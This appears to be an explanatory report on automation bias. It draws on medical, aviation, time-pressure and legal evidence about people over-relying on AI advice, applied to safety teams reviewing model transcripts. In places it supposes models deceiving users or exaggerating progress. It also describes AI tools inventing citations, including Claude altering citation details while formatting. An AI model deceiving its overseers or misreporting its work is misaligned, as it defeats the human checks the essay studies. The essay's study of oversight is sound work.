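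| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

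Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have rated the difficult images unaided, and part of each drop reflects how much correct suggestions helped. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) also points out, in a critical review of the medical evidence, that the simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment establishes that radiologists at every level can be misled by wrong suggestions, but its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary screening.

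In a smaller study of omission errors, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Sánchez treats the result only as a signal because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. The result closely resembles that of Skitka's students, who stopped noticing events that the aid did not announce.

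It is less clear that machines cause a special kind of deference. In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the physicians' diagnoses suffered by a similar amount in both cases. Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but she compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, which cannot separate the effect of a machine from the effect of advice in general. If advice itself is the problem, replacing the AI assistant's grade with a senior colleague's would not solve it, and the reviewer would still need to form her own view before seeing either one.

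### Physicians who had studied AI

These doctors may have known little about how AI goes wrong. The physicians in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), are closer to a safety team because all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the advice on three cases.

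The physicians given the faulty advice reasoned less accurately than those given the unmodified advice. Errors in the advice affected their conclusions even though they had chosen to consult the model and had recently studied the technology.

The trial rules out the assumption that people who understand language models will reliably spot their mistakes. It does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done much worse. Twenty hours of teaching is also much less than a career spent studying model failures.

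Physicians can also gain too little from a model that is right. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. The physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, kept to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

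Sánchez offers an explanation for both over-reliance and wasted advice. To check a diagnosis that a model has written in fluent prose, a doctor has to do much the same reasoning as she would to reach one herself. If she cannot do that quickly, she has no good way to tell which advice to accept, however accurate the model is on average. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits Romeo and Conti's point that hard-to-verify output encourages over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review from 2026, reports the same link.

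### What happens to skills

Checking a machine requires the skill to do some of its work, and people may lose that skill if the machine does the work every day. The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

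Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 patients during the 648 later examinations, but they found them in 145.

The study was not randomised, so other changes could have produced some or all of the fall. The patients in the second period may have been healthier, the season may have mattered, or detection may already have been declining. The association with AI remained after statistical adjustment for several factors, but the adjustment could not account for factors that nobody recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether the change lasts. Doctors used to a highlighted screen may have looked less carefully without it rather than lost skill, and they might correct that within days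 if they knew.

In one randomised trial of 685 patients, the same type of AI system raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for this gain, as long as the AI is always available and works. An AI safety team is less able to accept that loss, because it needs people who can judge a model's conduct when the team has reason to doubt the assistant.

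In aviation, the skills most at risk from automation appear to be mental ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) reports that airline pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the aircraft reasonably well after years of automated flight. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. This is an association, and pilots whose minds wander may differ in other ways, but it suggests that pilots can keep their judgement if they stay mentally involved while they supervise.

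For a safety researcher, running an evaluation script might be the equivalent of handling the aircraft. She is unlikely to forget how to do that, but more likely to get worse at recognising when a result looks wrong.

### Why AI-supported screening worked in Sweden

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic view of machine advice comes from Sweden's national breast-screening programme. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both approaches correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

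The radiologists achieved this with about 44% less reading. To check whether the reduced reading led to missed cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI-supported approach was no worse.

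How the Swedish programme used the AI probably matters a great deal. The system gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists still read every examination, with one reader for most and two for those with the highest scores. They therefore spent less time on images that were probably normal and more on those that might show cancer.

The AI's output was also easy to check. Sánchez argues that a mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, so she can check the spot herself within seconds, without having to accept a conclusion or reconstruct a chain of reasoning. A safety team could copy part of this by having its assistant rank transcripts and highlight the exact lines that look suspicious, instead of reporting that a model showed no signs of deception.

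The Swedish trial measured the overall results of radiologists working with AI, not what they did when the AI was wrong, so it does not show that they resisted bad advice. A reliable AI can improve screening even if readers get no better at catching its mistakes. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time after correct suggestions and 45.5% after wrong ones. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, as in that experiment, their overall accuracy is about 71%. If only 2% are wrong, it rises to almost 82%, although the readers are just as likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion.

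The Swedish researchers could also count what they missed, which safety teams mostly cannot do. A cancer that screening misses usually grows until somebody finds it, so the researchers could compare the misses in the two groups and settle whether faster reading had let more cancers through. However, the trial tested one AI system in one country, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them.

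### Where expertise helps

The radiologists' results suggest that expertise is a partial defence, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do. Pilots seem to show the opposite. According to Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, the more experienced professional pilots in the 1998 study showed more automation bias. They also cite experiments by Victor Riley, who found that experienced pilots were more likely than students to rely inappropriately on an automated system after it had failed. Gawron reports that in one of these experiments, a third of the pilots kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

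These findings may be less contradictory than they look. Experts owe much of their advantage to recognising patterns quickly, which works well with physical cues. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* gives the example of an experienced pilot who looks out of the window and recognises when to descend, while a novice has to calculate. Quick recognition works badly with electronic data, because the same number can mean different things in different modes and the important reading may be on another screen. Experts then have to reason through the information step by step, as novices would, and confidence in a familiar pattern can lead them to stop too soon. In one study of cockpit displays, pilots often looked directly at the indicator that showed something was wrong and still missed the problem because they misunderstood how the system worked.

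A radiologist can compare a suggestion with the image, whereas the pilots in the simulator could mostly only compare one electronic report with others. A safety researcher may be in either position, depending on how her team works. If she reads the transcript, she can use what she knows about how models evade questions or exaggerate their progress. She can use little of that knowledge if she sees only a table of scores, and long experience with tables that turned out to be right may make her less careful.

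Learning how a system works should help prevent the kind of mistake the pilots made at their displays. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu describe an 18-hour classroom course on cockpit automation. Afterwards, student pilots averaged between 82% and 91% on a written exam and a simulator check. These scores show that the students understood the automation, but not that they would question it on a busy flight. The researchers also report some success with training that shows people their own errors of judgement and lets them practise a better method, but find that warning people about bias is not enough.

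Expertise seems to offer the least protection when the machine misses something and gives no sign of it. The British screening readers found many more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked when they worked without it. A senior researcher may see at once that an assistant has misdescribed a transcript she is reading, but her experience cannot help if the assistant never shows her the transcript.

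## Deciding with AI against the clock: what experiments on time pressure found

A senior researcher may also miss a deceptive transcript because she has no time to open it. Experiments only partly support the assumption, common among writers on automation, that people rely more on machines when time is short because accepting an answer is quicker than working one out. The assumption holds in some settings but not in others, and part of the difference seems to come from whether people see the machine's answer before forming their own. Where it holds, the week before a release is a bad time to ask people to check an AI assistant's work.

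The usual explanation is anchoring. According to *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), moving away from the first answer takes time, so people in a hurry stop too close to it. Suppose an assistant estimates that 5% of a model's transcripts are deceptive, and a reviewer revises the figure upwards as she reads. She might reach 15% in an hour but only 8% in ten minutes. Stopping early can be sensible, because each gain in accuracy takes more time.

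### Puzzles with a timer on the screen

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest support for the common claim. In the online experiment, 316 people played doctors to sick aliens. In each puzzle, they had to work out the best medicine from an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

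Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer, and a smaller group had no AI. About half of the participants worked with a timer that turned red after the suggested 60 seconds per alien. In the table, bad advice means a wrong or inferior recommendation, and a score of 1 means choosing the best medicine every time.

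| When people saw the AI's answer | Bad advice accepted, no timer | Bad advice accepted, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41 |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 55 |
| Never | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 44 |

The timer clearly increased over-reliance among people who saw the recommendation before answering. Among those who answered first, the increase was less than half as large and could easily be due to chance.

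Yet both groups' scores barely fell under time pressure, while people without AI did much worse. People in a hurry accepted more bad advice but still gained from having the AI, so a manager who looked only at the scores would see little reason to worry.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people work with and without the timer in alternating five-minute blocks, and found no clear rise in over-reliance with the timer. People who had worked against the timer kept working quickly without it, which may have hidden its effect.

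A study by Tatasciore and Loft gave a result closer to that of the larger experiment. Participants received automated advice on which unmanned vehicles to choose for missions, and they noticed fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes the study.

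### Measuring the pull of advice

Counting accepted errors works when an answer is simply right or wrong. Many judgements are estimates, and advice can pull an estimate part of the way. Researchers measure this pull with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a reviewer reads some transcripts and estimates that 10% of them contain misleading progress reports, while the assistant estimates 30%. If she settles on 15%, the weight is (15 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.25, because she has moved a quarter of the way. If she settles on 25%, it is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if her first estimate matched it.

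A high weight on advice can be justified. If the true figure is 28%, the reviewer who moved to 25% did better than the one who stopped at 15%. On average, people move about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway would generally be sensible when the advice is independent and well meant. The formula measures how much advice influenced someone, but we can only tell whether they relied on it too much if we know the correct answer.

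### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The correct answers were known. Pathologists make this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images and no time limit for the rest.

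Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of test. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the expert moved their estimate across that line to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments, turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. That rate would be higher if it were calculated only from cases in which the expert started out right and the AI was wrong, since this error could occur only in those cases.

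Experts made 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make such changes more common. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, with estimates missing the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. But the errors varied widely within each group of 19, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance, so it is more a reason for further study than an established effect.

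The evidence that experts gave more weight to the AI when hurried is somewhat stronger. The average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. To keep every value between 0 and 1, the researchers used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of a change:

|final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This version can register influence where there was none. An expert might ignore the AI's figure of 30% but happen to say 10% in the first round and 15% in the second. Her weight would be 5 ÷ (15 + 5), or 0.25, the same as if the AI had persuaded her to move a quarter of the way to its figure. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which could raise the average weight without any extra reliance on the AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it couldn't measure how much estimates drift on their own in two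 weeks.

The AI still helped overall, reducing the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to about 12. The countdown also did less damage when they had the AI. More experienced experts gave its estimates less weight. For a safety team, the more useful warning may be that some experts can abandon correct judgements even when average accuracy improves.

### Experiments in which hurry did not increase over-reliance

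In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 485 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

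Participants could consult a chatbot on all but one of the puzzles. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some and the tempting wrong answer on others. About half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with it. It did not make people rely on the chatbot more. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles with or without the limit, and those who did followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. They followed its correct answers less often under the limit (67.4%, against 80.3%), perhaps partly because some ran out of time.

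*Split-Second Decisions* reports a similar result for military cadets and officers. They played drone pilots deciding whether to bomb a target, sometimes with advice from an AI system, and some of that advice was obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect. The result may not apply to subtle errors, since even a hurried officer can reject an obvious one.

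Salatino and colleagues ran a very similar task with 36 cadets and officers, who had either 4 or 15 seconds per decision. The time limit had no reported effect on how often participants attacked, but they felt slightly less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average responsibility rating fell from 73 to 71 with the shorter limit, and from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice. These changes are small and self-reported, and people can feel less responsible without checking less carefully.

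### Pressure from money and pressure from time

Safety teams work under deadlines, but they also know that a mistake could have serious consequences, which might make them more careful. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared these two kinds of pressure. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, which was wrong half the time, and then gave a final answer. The usual reward was 50 cents for each correct answer.

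When participants would also lose 80 cents for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so taking more care may not have revealed any more useful evidence. Similarly, fear of being wrong may not help a reviewer who cannot tell from a transcript whether a model is deceiving her.

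In another part of the experiment, participants earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, leaving about 10 seconds unused. With no limit, they took about 30. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

The time limit did the most damage when the AI gave a written explanation for its opinion. Participants then abandoned more of their own correct answers and adopted fewer of the AI's correct ones. If they had simply deferred more, they would have accepted more good advice as well as more bad. Hurry seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, and Shaw and Nave's figures tentatively suggest the same.

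Shaw and Nave had more success when they combined payment with feedback. In a further experiment with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they were not rejecting its answers indiscriminately.

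Participants still failed to catch more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback seems the more likely cause, since bonus pay alone had no consistent effect in the carbon dioxide study by Beck and colleagues. But feedback is harder for a safety team to provide, because a reviewer who approves a transcript summary seldom learns whether she was right unless a colleague already knew the answer.

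### Answering before seeing the advice

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested the effect of time pressure with advice in either position. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage for threats. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid, and some had a less reliable one.

In one experiment, participants saw the aid's advice before they inspected the bag. Time pressure harmed their performance as much as it harmed that of people working alone. In a second experiment, participants inspected the bag before they saw the advice, and only the people without an aid did worse under time pressure. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment.

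Whether the advice comes before or after the search probably matters because it changes how people use the few seconds they have. A screener who already knows that the aid has marked a bag safe may look just long enough to feel comfortable agreeing. If she has searched the bag herself, she can compare the advice with her own judgment, and it can help her catch something she missed in her hurry.

In a related experiment, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*) had 45 novices uncover each X-ray image bit by bit with a mouse. When they had 5 seconds instead of 10, they uncovered less of the bags that contained no threat. Screeners can stop searching once they find a knife, but they have to search the whole bag to know that it is safe. If the same is true of reviewing transcripts, time pressure will most weaken the finding that a release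 depends on, which is that the model did nothing wrong.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, report a result that seems to contradict the common claim. Their participants also answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they followed it more often when they had longer to make the final decision. This makes sense if people who run out of time keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's when it comes first and their own when they have to answer first.

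This explanation fits the alien puzzles, where the timer had a clear effect only on people who saw the recommendation at the start. It does not fully explain Haduong and Smith's results, because their participants always answered first and the time limit still led some of them to give up correct answers. Answering first therefore protects people only partly, and it may protect them less when they have little confidence in their own judgement.

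Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes time. In the alien experiment, people with a timer spent 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 when they did not. A team could save some of that time by reserving the procedure for hard cases and for the people who need it most. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how much they over-relied on the AI, which stayed fairly stable throughout the session. Under time pressure, the half who over-relied more scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it needs a new test.

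Independent judgement doesn't protect a reviewer when the assistant makes the same mistake she does, because its advice then confirms her error. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), by some of the same pathology researchers, studied this problem. A reviewer who misreads a model's evasive answer as honest will feel surer of herself if the assistant misreads it too.

Still, thinking first takes little effort, and the advice to do so is reasonably well supported. Shaw recommends it to ordinary users in Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), although his own experiments with Nave did not test it. On a safety team, the software could hide the assistant's grade until the reviewer has entered her own. Just asking her not to look at a visible grade would be a much weaker safeguard.

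### When a human check makes the result worse

All this assumes that people should check an aid's advice. In Rieger and Manzey's bag-screening experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. People rejected some of its correct advice and accepted some of its mistakes. If the same happens in grading, a safety team might get more accurate grades by accepting its AI assistant's grades unchecked.

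The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. Suppose an assistant grades 1,000 transcripts and gets 50 wrong. A tired reviewer corrects 20 of those errors but also changes 40 grades that were right, leaving 70 errors. Her review would improve the results only if she made fewer than 20 of the 950 correct grades wrong, or about 2%. If a better assistant made only five errors and she corrected two, she could make at most one of the 995 correct grades wrong and still improve the results. A more accurate assistant therefore leaves less room for a reviewer's own mistakes.

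This is a good argument against having people override an assistant case by case on routine work, if someone has measured the assistant's accuracy on the same kind of material and all errors are about equally serious. Under those conditions, a team would do better to let the assistant grade most of the transcripts and give its reviewers other work.

The argument is much weaker when nobody knows how accurate the assistant is. Rieger and Manzey could compare the aid with the human team because they knew which bags contained a threat. A safety team usually doesn't know in advance which of a new model's transcripts contain a problem. It has to estimate the assistant's error rate by having people check a sample, and without that check it can't know whether the assistant is accurate enough to be left alone.

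Counting errors also hides how serious each one is. Suppose the 20 errors the reviewer corrected were missed cases of the model deceiving its user, and the 40 errors she introduced were false alarms. If a colleague can clear each false alarm in ten minutes, the team finds 20 cases of deception for less than seven hours of extra work. Most teams would gladly accept that before a release, even though the total number of errors went up.

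A team can also avoid much of the harm by sending the transcript to another person, who has seen neither grade, whenever a reviewer disagrees with the assistant. The reviewer in the example did damage because her grade replaced the assistant's. Under this rule, her mistakes would still take up time but need not enter the results.

Swaroop and colleagues offer some evidence that human judgement can add to an AI's. The half of their participants who over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without AI, with or without the timer. This is partly circular, because the researchers chose these people partly by how well they resisted bad advice. But when they sorted participants by their behaviour in the first ten minutes, the less reliant half still generally did better than the AI alone in the second ten.

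A reviewer can add even more when she has evidence the assistant did not use. Luggage screeners judge the same image as their aid, but a safety researcher can rerun the test or try the grading script on cases with known answers.

### From seconds to weeks

The experiments put people under time pressure for 4 to 60 seconds at a time. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that real pathologists hurry because they have many cases to get through, not because each case has a countdown. A safety team is in much the same situation before a release. A researcher may have three days to judge 2,000 transcripts, with no time limit on any single one.

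Unlike most participants in these experiments, she can respond to time pressure by skipping some of the checking. Suppose she had planned to read 200 of the 2,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and that she catches 80% of the assistant's errors in those she reads. She would find about 8% of all its errors. If pressure made her half as careful, she would find 4%. If she stayed just as careful but read only 50 transcripts, she would find 2%. An experimenter who measured how much weight she gave the assistant's advice on those 50 would see no effect of time pressure.

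Whole checks can disappear in the same way. A team that is two days behind might cancel its test of the grading script but still read every transcript on its list attentively. That would be complete over-reliance on the script, even though no one had made a hasty judgement. None of these experiments measured the loss of whole checks. The closest evidence comes from the luggage screeners who uncovered less of each safe bag, but they still had to look at every bag.

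A researcher with a longer deadline also has options that could protect her, such as asking a colleague for help, dropping a less important evaluation or arguing for a later release. Someone with 4.5 seconds can only press a key. Whether the researcher uses those options depends as much on her manager and organisation as on her own attention.

Some of the laboratory results may still apply over weeks. Haduong and Smith's participants rushed more than their time limit required, and Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after the timer was gone. If a team behaves the same way, moving the release date back a week will not restore the checks it dropped unless someone puts them back on the schedule.

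## Lawyers who filed invented citations despite the penalties

Lawyers have kept filing invented cases even though they have known since 2023 that AI models make them up. That year, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, as *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts. One of them had done the research with ChatGPT, and the other had signed the brief without looking the cases up. A safety team that skips reading transcripts can say that the reading takes days, but a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and is personally responsible for filing it.

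### How many cases, and whose

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

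The total is still rising, but new cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. A little over halfway through the fourth, he had logged 117, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter. The real fall may be smaller, because he will probably find more decisions from recent months. The 2026 figures and the 712 earlier decisions add up to 2,102, more than 200 below the total, so he must have found that many older decisions late.

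Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered". Most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, so the total is a poor measure of how often lawyers file invented citations.

Courts cannot always tell where an invented case came from. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted checking too little but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court referred her for possible discipline without settling whether she had used it, because a lawyer has to verify her citations however she found them.

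### A footnote that Claude formatted

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accuse Anthropic of misusing song lyrics to train Claude. In April 2025 Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, proposed a statistical margin of error in her expert evidence. Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, one of the world's largest law firms, found a real journal article that supported her.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduces the explanation that Ivana Dukanovic, an associate at the firm, gave the court. She had given Claude the link to the article and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed these errors and other wording errors introduced during the formatting, including a wrong title for a different source.

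Fortune (2025) reports that the volume and page numbers were also correct. The link led to a real article on the right subject, so anyone who clicked it would have seen the mistake only by comparing the article's title and authors with the footnote. The lawyers had also found the article themselves, so they had little reason to suspect that the citation described one that did not exist.

The publishers' side checked the citation, and one of their lawyers told the court that Chen had cited an imaginary report. The *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) then objected to Anthropic's description of the error as "an honest citation mistake", because the false details appeared in a sworn declaration. The magistrate judge struck the part of Chen's evidence that relied on the citation.

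The firm did run a check. Claude introduced the error during formatting, after the hard part of the work, finding a suitable source, was done. A safety team could make the same mistake by verifying a table of results on Wednesday and asking its assistant to tidy the table for the system card on Thursday. If the assistant changes a figure, the team will be falsely reassured by Wednesday's check. Somebody has to compare the final version with the original data.

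### Corrections that were also wrong

Some lawyers have repeated the error straight after being caught. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* (June 2026) describes how lawyers for an American campaign group filed a brief with fake cases, then filed a corrected brief with more fake cases.

Another lawyer learned that his filing contained invented quotations attributed to real cases. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

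These lawyers knew what kind of error to look for and knew that a judge was watching, so a larger fine seems unlikely to have helped. They seem to have fixed the errors others had pointed out without checking the rest of their work, as a team might fix one bug in a grading script without checking for it elsewhere. These cases may not be typical, though, because lawyers who corrected their briefs properly don't make headlines.

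Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented citations have persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Specialist research software also invents material, at rates of 17% to 33% according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers may also come across AI output without looking for it. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary case to the High Court in 2026. The Guardian, quoted by guestposter in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an ordinary internet search.

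### The same mistake among AI researchers

Lawyers' poor understanding of the technology probably doesn't fully explain these filings, because researchers who study language models have published invented references too. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented citations in about 53 papers. Two of the citations gave the lead author as "Firstname Lastname".

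Between three and five experts had reviewed each paper. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) judged 66 of the 100 citations to be complete inventions and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. Some carried a working link to an unrelated paper. Ansari argues that such features got the citations past reviewers who made only quick checks. That may be true of some, but nobody who looked at "Firstname Lastname" could have found it plausible. Ansari also gives a likelier explanation, that reviewers don't normally check references. The authors did have that duty, and they failed in it in about one paper in ninety.

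GPTZero's software flags any citation it cannot find online, and a person then decides whether it was invented. The company says the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but also flags many real ones. Even a citation confirmed as invented may have a real source. One team whose paper was flagged replied that its reference was a garbled version of a real article and supplied the correct details.

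Automated citation checks can be badly wrong. In January 2026 an audit of 50 survey papers reported that 17% of their citations could not be traced. After a reader queried the figures, the author checked the papers' source files and found that most of the failures came from his own software, which had misread the PDFs. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. Nine of the 13 combined real and invented details, and an automated comparison of author names flagged only two of those nine. Such tools have multiplied, and *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for testing them, notes that it is unclear which ones to trust.

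The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tried to match 111 million references to known publications. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the audit measured that rate before language models came into wide use and counted only the excess as invented. It estimates that 2025 papers in four large collections contain about 147,000 invented references. By August 2025, the share of references that were invented ranged from 0.21% in one biology collection to 1.91% in a social science one. In biology preprints that were later published in journals, 85% of the invented references remained after peer review.

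Conferences have begun to check citations themselves. ICLR (2026), another major machine-learning conference, ran an automated system over its submissions. The system raised many false alarms, for instance over translated foreign titles, so the organisers rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it. ACL, a conference on language processing, ran a similar check just before publication and rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted.

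The software makes this practical. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in ICLR's submissions, which leaves people to examine about one in 78. The ACL result also suggests that rules and rejections are not enough to deter invented citations. ACL already required authors to verify every citation, and its reviewers had already had other papers rejected for the same fault, yet more than 100 papers reached the last stage with invented references.

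### What a penalty can do

A lawyer who weighs up the risk should find it worthwhile to check her citations if she counts the damage to her career as well as the fine. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each takes two minutes to look up, so checking them all takes an hour. She thinks that one such brief in 500 contains an invented case, and that if hers did, she would have an even chance of being caught and fined $5,000. Her expected fine is $5. If the damage to her career brings the total cost to $500,000, her expected loss is $500, and an hour of checking looks worthwhile.

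How much a penalty motivates a lawyer to check depends on how often she thinks the tool makes errors. As models improve, her estimate falls, and the same penalty gives her less reason to check. If she thinks the tool never invents a case, no fine is large enough to matter. Liability therefore works best on people who already suspect that something may be wrong. In the Concord case, the lawyers had a reason to check and did, but the fear of embarrassment gave them no way to know that they should compare the title.

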